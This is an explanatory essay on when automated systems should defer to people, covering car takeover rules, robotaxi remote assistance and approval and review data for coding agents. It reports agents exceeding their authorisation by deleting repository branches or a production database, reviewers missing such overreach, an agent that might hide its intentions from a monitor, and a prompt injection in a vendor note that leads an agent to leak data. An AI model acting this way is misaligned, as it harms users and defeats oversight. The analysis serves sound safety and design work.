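A driver may have only seconds to take over from an automated system, whereas a child-welfare team has minutes to discuss a case. A conditionally automated car drives itself on certain roads, where the driver may look away but is expected to take over when asked. UN Regulation No. 157, which covers automated lane keeping on motorways in Europe and several other countries, sets rules for this handover.

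The car first issues a warning called a transition demand, which it must make more insistent within four seconds. If the driver has not taken over, the car begins a "minimum risk manoeuvre", in which it turns on its hazard lights and slows to a stop. It must normally wait at least ten seconds before starting this, but can start at once after a severe failure. Until the driver takes over, the car must keep driving and react to an imminent collision by itself.

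At 130 km/h, the highest speed the regulation allows, a car travels about 360 metres in ten seconds. Braking to a stop at 4 metres per second squared, the normal limit for the manoeuvre, takes another nine seconds and 160 metres. If the driver does not respond, the car must therefore drive itself safely for about half a kilometre after requesting a takeover. Simulator studies suggest that a distracted driver needs close to ten seconds to take over, so some drivers will not be ready in time.

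A driverless taxi has nobody on board to take over. Waymo operates such taxis in several American cities, and its cars send questions to remote workers, such as which way to go around a blocked lane. Waymo says the worker supplies information and the car stays in control. Under this arrangement, a one-second connection delay is much less dangerous than it would be if the worker were steering.

This arrangement needs few people. In a February 2026 letter to Senator Edward Markey, Waymo reported having about 70 remote assistants on duty at any time for about 3,000 cars, or about one for every 43 cars. That ratio works only if few cars need help at the same time.

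In December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco turned off traffic lights across much of the city. According to Waymo, its cars can treat an unlit signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send a remote worker a request for confirmation. They passed more than 7,000 unlit signals that day, and the sudden rise in requests created a backlog. Some cars waited so long for an answer that they added to the traffic jams. Waymo responded by changing the software to give cars information about power cuts, so that they would proceed more readily.

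A rough calculation shows how quickly a backlog can form. Suppose each of 3,000 cars needs help once an hour and each request takes a worker 30 seconds to answer. Seventy workers would be busy 36% of the time. If 1,000 of the cars then need help every five minutes, the work rises to 167% of what the staff can handle. Hiring enough people for such a day would leave most of them idle on ordinary days.

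### Why the fallback matters more than speed

Suppose a fleet makes 100,000 urgent requests, and staff answer 99% of them in time. If one in ten of the unanswered requests leads to a crash, there will be 100 crashes. Faster staff who answer 99.9% in time would reduce that to 10. But if the cars can stop safely and only one in 1,000 unanswered requests leads to a crash, there will be one crash even with the slower staff.

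A fallback also works when the network fails or hundreds of cars need help at once, when faster human answers would be of little use. With a good fallback, a late answer usually causes a delay instead of an injury, so the designer can give people enough time to understand the question. This should make their answers more accurate.

Stopping is not always safe, however. A car that stops at an unlit junction may block a fire engine, and a car that stops in a motorway lane may be hit from behind. The right fallback depends on the situation, which the system may misjudge. In October 2023, a vehicle struck a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise. The Cruise car hit her and stopped. Its software then misidentified the collision as a side impact, so the car tried to pull over and dragged her about six metres. Pulling over is a sensible response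 to many collisions, but here the car should have stayed where it was until a person had checked what happened.

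## Records from language-model agents in use

Programming agents have sent questions to people far more often than driverless taxis, which only occasionally send one to their remote staff. This is because Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex originally requested approval for any action outside a narrow set of permissions. Records of these approval requests show how people answer when they are working on their own projects.

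### Approvals, rejected plans and skipped checks

Claude Code users approve 97% of requests to carry out a single action but reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval, according to figures Anthropic published in August 2026.

Anthropic takes the high approval rate for commands as a sign that many users click through without reading. The lower approval rate for plans fits that explanation, but it doesn't measure attention. Most commands are harmless, so a careful user would approve nearly all of them too. A user may reject a safe plan because they prefer a different design, and doing so wastes little because the agent has not yet done the work.

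Many users had arranged not to receive permission requests. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed. Among people who used the agent from the command line, 48% had written a standing rule that in practice allowed almost any command, such as one approving every Python program in advance.

Approving requests without reading them properly can be reasonable. Suppose a request takes 15 seconds to read properly, and one command in 5,000 does damage that takes eight hours to repair. Reading 5,000 requests takes about 21 hours and saves at most eight. But if a command could wipe a company's production database, reading each request is worth the 15 seconds.

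### Mistaken approvals

The records show whether users approved each request but not whether they were right to, so they cannot show how many approvals were mistaken. Suppose users receive 10,000 requests to approve commands, ten of them dangerous, and reject 300. Users may also reject harmless commands that they find unhelpful, so the 300 rejections could include all ten dangerous commands or only one. The approval rate is 97% in both cases, but in the second, users approved nine dangerous commands.

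An earlier post, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, reported an approval rate of 93%. If the rate really rose, the agent may have proposed better commands, or users may have read them less carefully.

To count mistaken approvals, someone would have to check a random sample of approved actions, with enough context to know what the user wanted. The experiment with 1,053 testers could measure an error rate only because the researchers had planted a command they knew was dangerous.

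### A change of expert

In August 2026, Anthropic made an automated reviewer the default for new sessions on most of its subscription plans. In learning-to-defer terms, this changes the expert for routine cases from the person to a second model, so fewer cases reach the person.

The agent can read information and edit files inside the project without review, and the user can check and undo those edits later. The reviewer examines all other actions in two stages. A quick filter flags anything doubtful, and the reviewer then reasons at length about the flagged actions. In a test on 10,000 real actions from Anthropic's staff, the filter flagged 8.5% of the harmless actions, and the second stage reduced the share of harmless actions blocked to 0.4%. The reviewer receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions but not the agent's explanations, so a persuasive explanation cannot sway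 it.

After a block, the agent usually looks for a safer method or asks the user. If the reviewer blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval, or ends the run if the agent is unattended. The limit of twenty is the same however long the session is. At a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, 5,000 harmless actions would produce an average of twenty false alarms, enough to reach the limit.

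*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar system for Codex and illustrates it with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside a sandbox, a restricted environment that limits which files the agent can change and blocks network access. The other 720 would each have interrupted the user under manual approval. The automated reviewer approved 713 of them and denied seven. The agent found another way to proceed after four of the denials, and only three cases reached the user. OpenAI's documentation says the feature changes who reviews the agent's requests without giving the agent more permissions.

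A person with three requests to answer can spend more time on each than a person with 720. But the three are unusual cases, so the old approval records are weak evidence of how well people will judge them. The person also cannot catch the reviewer's mistakes among the 713 approvals.

Anthropic measured such mistakes on 52 real actions in which its agent had gone beyond what the user authorised. The reviewer let through 17%, or about nine. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. The sample includes only actions that an employee refused or someone flagged later, so it leaves out unnoticed ones. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer detected the danger but misclassified the action as one the user had agreed to. Anthropic concedes that the reviewer is arguably a step backwards for anyone who carefully checks every action.

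### Comparing harm in real sessions

Anthropic compared manual approval with automated review in real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged. A model graded the sessions for serious harmful actions that the user had not explicitly requested. It found such actions in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with automated review.

These are shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions. If the safety system flagged automated sessions 2.6 times as often as manual ones, serious harm would be equally common in both overall. Users also choose the mode to suit the work. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) quotes an engineer who returns to manual checks when he changes production infrastructure, where a mistake can do the most damage. Manual sessions could therefore contain more serious harm even if people reviewed actions as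 well as the model does.

The engineer explains his choice by weighing the time saved against how catastrophic a mistake would be, which is the threshold rule in plain terms. Engineers at two other companies make an exception for work that involves other people. One reviews the agent's comments on colleagues' code before they go out, and the other does not let the automated reviewer approve emails or chat messages. Vorwerck works for Anthropic and interviewed satisfied customers, so these accounts show how some people divide the work but not how well that division works.

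Automated review can also miss problems that usage records do not measure. Trębacz and colleagues warn that their reviewer examines an action only when it would cross the sandbox boundary, and that a model hiding its intentions could make a request look harmless. The boundary may also allow actions that the user's instructions do not. For instance, an agent might have access to an email account but permission to write to only one client.

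Agents doing real work have gone beyond what their users intended. In one case from Anthropic's log of internal incidents, an agent misread an instruction and deleted remote branches of a code repository. In another, an agent tried to change a production database.

### How often agents ask and users interrupt

An agent can stop because the product's permission settings require approval or because it is unsure what the user wants. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers both, using data from late 2025 and early 2026. It counts interruptions per turn, where a turn runs from when the agent starts working to when it stops.

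| | Less experienced users | More experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions with all actions approved automatically | about 20% (under 50 sessions) | over 40% (by 750 sessions) |
| Turns the user interrupted | 5% (around 10 sessions) | around 9% |

Anthropic concludes that experienced users switch from approving each action to monitoring the agent and stepping in when necessary. Some of the increase in interruptions would happen even if they watched the agent no more closely, because users who have turned approvals off can no longer stop it by refusing an action and have to interrupt instead. Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, as Anthropic notes, and people who stay for 750 sessions may have worked differently from the start.

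Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Users also interrupted it more often as complexity increased, but the rise was slower. The agent most often stopped to offer a choice between approaches (35%), and users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%). Asking more often on hard tasks is sensible, but Anthropic acknowledges that the agent may ask unnecessary questions or stop at the wrong moments.

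Anthropic's data from other companies' agents seem to show the opposite pattern. People were involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on complex ones. Both findings can be true, because a complex task may involve more questions and also many more actions between them. A model made these classifications and sometimes reported human involvement where there was none, so both percentages may be too high.

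*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) is an independent study of almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to publish their logs. In the Claude Code sessions, the agent asked for clarification in about 3% of turns, while users interrupted in 3.5% to 5.2%, depending on how much of the code the agent wrote. Anthropic had found the reverse, with the agent stopping to ask more often than users interrupted. The difference may come from the users, the period or how each team identified a question.

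Users in the independent data mostly objected after the agent had finished a turn. According to a model's labels, about 46% of their prompts corrected the agent, rejected its work or reported a failure. These objections were about equally common however much of the code the agent had written. But a scanning tool found 0.47 new security weaknesses per 1,000 lines where the agent had written almost all the code, compared with 0.12 where people had written all of it. The projects may have differed in other ways, but users who object at the same rate do not necessarily catch the same share of errors.

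Users can't always interrupt an agent or correct it afterwards, because there may be too little time to step in and the damage may be impossible to undo. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) lists a case in which a programming agent deleted a production database and its backups in about nine seconds. A developer running several agents at once would probably not have noticed in time. Even attentive users can find some products difficult to interrupt. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) found that in 5 of 30 products, users could not easily intervene or redirect the agent until it had finished.

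Very long turns were also rare in both sets of records. In Anthropic's data, the median turn lasted about 45 seconds, and by January 2026 one in a thousand lasted more than about 45 minutes. In the independent data, the median was about 20 seconds, and one in a thousand lasted more than 55 minutes. The rates of asking and interrupting therefore mostly describe short turns, and could be quite different for an agent working unattended overnight.

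### What human review costs

Human oversight of an agent can cost more than the model itself. McKinsey's *Where AI agents pay off* estimates that oversight accounts for 70% to 75% of the variable running costs of a bank's customer-service agent, and the model's tokens for 20% to 25%. Variable costs rise with the number of cases and exclude fixed costs such as the staff who maintain the agent. McKinsey does not explain how it arrived at these shares, and they apply to only one kind of agent.

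If these estimates are right, a bank should worry less about the price of the model than about how often its answers need checking. At the midpoints, people account for 72.5% of variable costs and tokens for 22.5%. Halving the price of tokens would then reduce variable costs by about 11%, while halving the amount of review would reduce them by about 36%. A model with twice the token cost would still lower variable costs if it cut review by more than 31%.

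McKinsey also expects specialists to review 10% to 20% of cases when an agent helps open bank accounts. In its example, going from 2,500 to 5,000 new customers a year costs about $5,000 more, or $2 per added customer. If 70% to 75% of that $2 pays for review, each review costs roughly $7 to $15. This estimate of c, the review cost in the threshold rule, is rough because it combines figures for two different banking agents.

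### The argument that agents erode oversight

These calculations treat the quality of review as fixed. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that using agents makes people worse at overseeing them. An agent produces more requests and information than a person can assess, so the person starts to approve by habit. As the agent takes over more of the work, the person also loses practice and stops following what it is doing. This leaves them least prepared for the rare case that needs an expert, which the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called an irony of automation in 1983.

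Mitchell and colleagues add that training could make the problem worse. If developers treat approvals as evidence of good work, and tired users approve whatever sounds confident and is easy to skim, later models will learn to produce more output like that. Users will then have even less reason to look closely.

This position paper presents the feedback loop as a possibility. Its evidence on people comes from research on earlier automation, studies of other AI tools and developers' accounts of their own work. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026), one of its sources, reports interviews with 17 experienced developers, 12 of whom worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers. Some treated passing tests as a guarantee that the agent's code was correct. The interviews show that skilled people take shortcuts, but not that their skill declined. The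 developers also set limits before the agent started and planned the work with it, so records of approvals and interruptions miss part of their oversight.

The companies that make agents reply that the problem is too many requests. Trębacz and colleagues argue that constant interruptions lead people to switch off the checks, write overly broad rules or approve commands they don't understand. If so, making fewer, better-chosen requests should restore some of the attention people give each one. Mitchell and colleagues partly agree, and recommend running automated checks before human review and letting people review related actions together.

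Fewer requests may reduce fatigue but make loss of practice worse. Someone who answers three requests for every 10,000 actions an agent takes has little chance to learn how it usually works, and may need a long time to understand each case. Mitchell and colleagues therefore also recommend that people regularly do the task without AI and take turns reviewing.

They also suggest planting known errors in an agent's output to see whether reviewers catch them. A company could do this for several months with two groups, one that receives every request and one that receives only selected requests. The comparison would show whether fewer requests improve people's judgement, whether the improvement lasts, and roughly how often people approve something they should have stopped. Mitchell and colleagues warn that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, and that employers could use the results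 to judge staff instead of improving the system.

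## Which deferral models carry over to long-running agents

The threshold rule still applies to an agent that works overnight, but the training methods carry over less well. They need many separate cases with known correct answers, and most assume that the expert replies immediately.

| Assumption of the standard model | Does it hold for an agent that works for hours? | What goes wrong | Extension that helps |
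|---|---|---|---|
| Cases are independent | No, each action changes the next situation | Harmless steps add up to a harmful result | Markov decision processes that keep the relevant history |
| The cost of an error is known | Roughly, if someone has checked how to undo the action | One threshold asks too often about drafts and too rarely about deletions | A separate threshold for each kind of action |
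| There is one right answer | For facts, but not for preferences | The system learns an average of several people's wishes | Asking the task's owner and saving the answer |
| The expert's information is fixed | No, it depends on what the agent passes on | A poor summary leads a good expert to the wrong answer | Choosing the information along with the expert |
| An answer closes the case | No, the agent still has to act on it | The answer arrives too late, or the agent misreads it | Switching policies that treat a reply as one step of the task |
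| The expert is present | Often not | The agent stalls or makes a costly guess | Time limits that depend on the action |

### Steps that depend on each other

A switching policy needs the relevant history in its state, but an approval prompt that shows only the next action leaves that history out. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send an auditor only the totals. A vendor's note contains malicious instructions, and the agent copies the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. It then asks to send report.csv to the auditor. The user has allowed both the tool and the recipient, so only the earlier steps show that sending the file would break the user's instruction.

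### Error costs that depend on recovery

The cost of an agent's error, K, depends heavily on whether someone can undo the error. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, set three conditions for undoing an action completely. A full record of the earlier state must exist, whoever took the action must be able to restore that state without help, and no outsider may have seen or acted on the change. With a backup, an agent can reverse a bad edit to a customer list, but it can't take back an email containing the list that went to the wrong person.

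Even a private edit can become harder to undo over time. In Waghmare and Sufi's tests, restoring a saved copy of a file also erased changes that another writer had made after the agent's edit. A method that compared the versions could remove only the agent's edit when the other writer's changes were in different paragraphs, but it left overlapping changes unresolved.

Waghmare and Sufi also sorted 536 agent tools into five classes of reversibility. When Sufi reviewed a sample with AI help, only 75 of 148 ratings matched the draft, and 67 were stricter. The sample overrepresented tools in the middle classes, so these figures don't give an error rate for the whole list, but they do suggest that a designer can't infer K from a tool's name. *POLAR* (2026) instead works out a sequence of steps to reverse the proposed action, which a person can inspect before approving the action.

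### Questions without a single right answer

An agent can look up some missing facts, such as a supplier's delivery time, but some questions have no right answer until someone makes a decision. For example, the shop's owner has to choose whether customers may combine a coupon with a loyalty discount. Turan (2026) argues in *Oversight Has a Capacity* that there is no true answer to which actions are "risky" either. A rejector trained on several people's approvals might therefore learn a tolerance for risk that suits none of them.

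The simplest remedy is to ask the user and save the answer. *An Architecture for Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) describes an agent that keeps the user's answers as "standing decisions" and reads them each time it resumes work, so it can proceed while the user is away. This works if the same question comes up again. But permission to overwrite test data shouldn't extend to live data, so the agent has to judge whether two situations are similar enough for the same answer to apply, as in Plaut and colleagues' theory of asking a mentor.

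### What the expert is told

In the standard model, the expert's information doesn't depend on the system's choices. A radiologist, for example, gets the same scan whatever the system does. But someone who answers a question three hours into an agent's task gets only what the agent passes on, so their accuracy depends partly on how well the agent summarizes the situation.

Suppose a manager is right 95% of the time when the summary includes the key fact and 60% of the time when it doesn't. If the agent includes the fact in 80% of its summaries, the manager is right 88% of the time (0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.60). The manager is the expert here, so the expert's error rate, q, is 12% instead of 5%. It could be higher still on the hardest cases, because an agent that needs help may not have recognised which fact matters and would then probably leave it out.

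Hossain and colleagues tested how much the display matters by asking 80 volunteers to approve or deny 12 requests each, half of which broke the user's instructions.

| What the reviewer sees | Violating requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
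| Details, original instruction and full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, with the links between steps drawn out | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The difference between the last two rows could be due to chance. Even with the best display, people approved almost a quarter of the violating requests.

The evidence in the last two rows came from a record of the agent's tool calls, so it did not depend on the account of an agent that might have been misled. In a separate test, the monitor that finds the links between steps detected 89.2% of 120 violations, so a reviewer who relied on it would get no warning about roughly one in nine.

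Montreuil and colleagues' extension of learning to defer jointly chooses the expert and the information to provide. It assumes a fixed list of information sources with known fees, but an agent writing a summary has far more options. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) suggests a message that names the outcome at stake, asks a question the person can answer in one line, lists the options, recommends one, and explains why the system can't decide. The recommendation saves time but could mislead, since people in the Serengeti experiment did worse when they saw a wrong prediction.

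### Answers that do not close the case

An agent has to interpret an answer and then carry on, and it may need to ask again. The standard model requires the system to use an expert's answer unchanged. Montreuil and colleagues' method allows the system to correct the answer, but it assumes that asking doesn't affect the outcome, just as requesting a forecast doesn't affect the weather. When an agent asks about its task, the outcome can change because the task moves on or stalls in the meantime. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* points out that if the agent keeps working, a rejection may arrive after later steps have built on the rejected one. If everything stops, one doubtful case can hold up unrelated, low-risk work.

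### Why labels for good escalations are scarce

Labelling a step as a good moment to ask requires knowing how the task would have ended both with and without the question, but a log records only one of these endings. Human judgement is a weak substitute, because intervening at any of several steps might have saved the same run. Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, cite a finding that always blaming the last step matches the labels 67% to 96% of the time on existing tests of failure diagnosis.

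Replaying failures in a simulated back office produces better labels. A model picks one step in a failed run and proposes a different action. The simulator returns to the moment before that step, makes the change, and lets the original agent continue five times. It also runs five continuations with the original action to measure how often the agent would have recovered anyway. If four of the five changed runs succeed and one of the five unchanged runs does, the change scores 60 percentage points (80% minus 20%).

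This takes a lot of work for each usable case. Canale and Soulis obtained 62 failures consistent enough to use from 792 first attempts at tasks. Such labels have to come from simulators because a company can't restore its customers' inboxes to an earlier state. Canale and Soulis's labels measure the effect of replacing an action. To measure the value of asking a question, the simulator would also need to reproduce a person's answer and response time.

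### When nobody answers

*Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2011) describes software assistants that managed meetings for a research group. The first version waited indefinitely for its user's answer while colleagues sat in the meeting room. The next version acted by itself if the user didn't answer within five minutes, and it once wrongly cancelled the group's weekly meeting this way.

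Both rules left out the costs of delays and wrong guesses. Suppose a delay costs 5 an hour and the agent guesses right with probability 0.8. A wrong guess costs 60 if the choice is reversible and 1,000 if it isn't. The person always answers correctly, and the example leaves out the cost of their time.

| Choice | Guess now | Wait one hour for the answer | Wait eight hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversible | 12 | 5 | 40 |
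| Irreversible | 200 | 5 | 40 |

The break-even wait is 2.4 hours for the reversible choice and 40 hours for the irreversible one. If an answer takes one hour, the agent should ask and wait for both choices. If it takes eight hours, the agent should guess on the reversible choice, log the question, and wait for an answer on the irreversible one.

The log matters because the figure of 60 holds only if someone finds a wrong guess while it is still easy to fix. If nobody reads the log and later work raises the loss from a wrong guess to 200, guessing is as bad on average as waiting eight hours.

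Some designs make the agent wait indefinitely for a human, while others set a time limit. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) defines escalation as suspending the agent until the approver responds. In *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (2026), an agent can ask a question with a list of options and a default that applies if nobody answers in time.

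A time limit helps when the agent can't predict how long the answer will take. Suppose one hour and eight hours are equally likely. For the reversible choice, guessing now costs 12 and waiting for the answer costs 22.5 on average. Waiting one hour, then guessing if no answer has come, costs an average of 11 (5 + 0.5 × 12), slightly less than either. For the irreversible choice, the same time limit costs 105 on average, while waiting for the answer still costs 22.5. An agent that applies a single time limit to all actions therefore repeats the mistake that cancelled the research meeting.

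Scerri and colleagues replaced fixed rules with planned sequences, such as asking the user, then postponing the meeting, then deciding alone only if there was still no answer. Planning the whole sequence mattered because an earlier version had postponed one meeting almost 50 times, five minutes at a time. They report that the new system made sensible decisions over months of daily use.

An agent can sometimes act before a human answers by making the step reversible. If a backup costs 3 and makes a deletion fully reversible, backing up and guessing costs 15, compared with 40 for waiting eight hours. Like a driverless car's safe stop, the backup limits the harm from a late answer. Waghmare and Sufi's design requires confirmation that the backup exists before treating the action as reversible.

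Waiting also costs less if the agent has other work. If it can spend six of the eight hours on unrelated tasks it would have to do anyway, only two hours are lost, at a cost of 10. Waiting then beats guessing even for the reversible choice. This doesn't help if the cost comes from delaying a customer who needs this particular answer. In *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), 15 of 20 deployments could run asynchronously, so delays may often cost little, but that doesn't show that they could wait overnight.

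Wang, Liu and Wang (2026) prove in *When Should AI Agents Ask?* that having other work can also make an agent ask sooner. Their agents can search old records for a missing fact or ask a person who is only sometimes available. In one example, the person is available half the time and the fact is in the records half the time. An agent with nothing else to do should search first, and it gets a human answer in 50% of cases. An agent with one more piece of work should ask at once and do that work while the person answers. If the person is away, it should search and withdraw the question if it finds the fact. This agent gets a human answer in 75% of cases but has a lower total cost, so an agent that asks less often isn't necessarily better.

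When several agents share one person, the best question to answer first can depend on all the others. Suppose agent A's task is urgent but the answer is probably in the records, while the answer agent B needs probably isn't. With only these two agents, the person should help A first. If a third agent also needs the person, it can be better to help B while A searches the records, because A will probably find the answer and leave the person free to help the third agent. In Wang and colleagues' model, agents never act on a guess, so the model leaves out the best option for the reversible choice above.

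### Comparing the designs

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) accepts that people can't approve every action in a long task. It recommends choosing points for human decisions based on risk and reversibility, and relaxing approval requirements as an agent proves reliable. But an agent's good record on reversible work may be weak evidence of how it will handle irreversible steps. The main designs differ in who chooses the points for human decisions and when.

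| Design | Best case | Main failure |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed approval rules | The dangerous actions are few and easy to list | Harm comes from a combination of permitted steps |
| Escalation chosen by the agent | The problem appears only during the work | A confidently wrong agent doesn't ask |
| Separate reviewer | The person is away and the record reveals the error | The reviewer doesn't know what the user wants |
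| Approval of plans | A wrong goal would waste the whole run | The agent departs from the plan or meets something it didn't cover |
| Batched questions | Choices are reversible and the person checks in regularly | Later work builds on a wrong guess |

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a typical fixed rule. The agent escalates if its estimated chance of success is too low, the action is irreversible, or the cost exceeds a budget. The rule is easy to check, but under it the agent escalates every irreversible action, however likely the action is to be right. If an error costs 1,000 and the agent is right 99.9% of the time, acting has an expected cost of 1, the same as a 12-minute delay in the example above.

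Fixed rules work better when they account for earlier steps. Waghmare and Sufi applied several rules to recorded agent runs. A rule that separated reading from writing would have required approval 1,895 times in 1,209 harmless runs, and it caught 18 of 29 harmful actions in runs where an attack had succeeded. A rule that also tracked whether the agent had read data caught all 29 with only nine more approval requests. All 11 extra catches came from treating web visits as a possible way to leak data, so the result may not extend to other attacks. *Magentic-UI* (2025) combines fixed rules with a separate reviewer. Developers mark each action as always, maybe or never irreversible, and a language model decides whether the "maybe" actions need approval.

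Of these designs, only escalation chosen by the agent relies on the agent to notice a gap as it works. The tests with simulated users showed that this can be unreliable, because the same model might ask often in one kind of task and rarely in another. A separate reviewer can catch some of what the agent misses, but a company shouldn't choose one by how well it explains past failures. Canale and Soulis had five models watch recorded runs and decide, before each irreversible action, whether to replace it. One of the best models at diagnosing finished runs was the worst at stepping in, and it scored 14.5 points lower on the same runs.

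A second model can bring in the user when an agent gets stuck. In *Just a Rather Very Intelligent Spoken Agent*, Chen and Chen (2026) use an intermediary model that summarises the problem for the user and passes the user's advice back to the agent. It also answers the user's spoken questions about progress without stopping the work. Across 34 tasks, the average score of an agent built on Claude Opus 4.7 rose from 64.0% to 75.8%, with 18 interventions. But GPT-5.4 powered both the simulated user and the intermediary model, so the gain may have come from a second model's advice rather than anything a human would add. The simulated user was also always available, and weaker intermediary models sometimes intervened at bad moments.

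Plan approval involves the person at the start, when changing direction takes little work. It would not have caught the invoice problem, because the user would have approved a plan to send only the totals. Plans also can't cover gaps that an agent discovers only by doing the work, as with most of the blockers in HiL-Bench.

Batching questions can make waiting worthwhile, because one wait can cover several of them. Suppose an agent has four open questions like the reversible one above, and the person will answer all of them in eight hours. Guessing on all four has an expected loss of 48, while waiting has a total loss of 40, so the agent should wait, even though it should guess if it had only one of these questions. If it guesses, it has only a 41% chance of getting all four right. When each choice builds on the one before, a wrong first guess can waste all the later work, so the agent should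 ask the person about the first choice before continuing, or work on something that doesn't depend on it.
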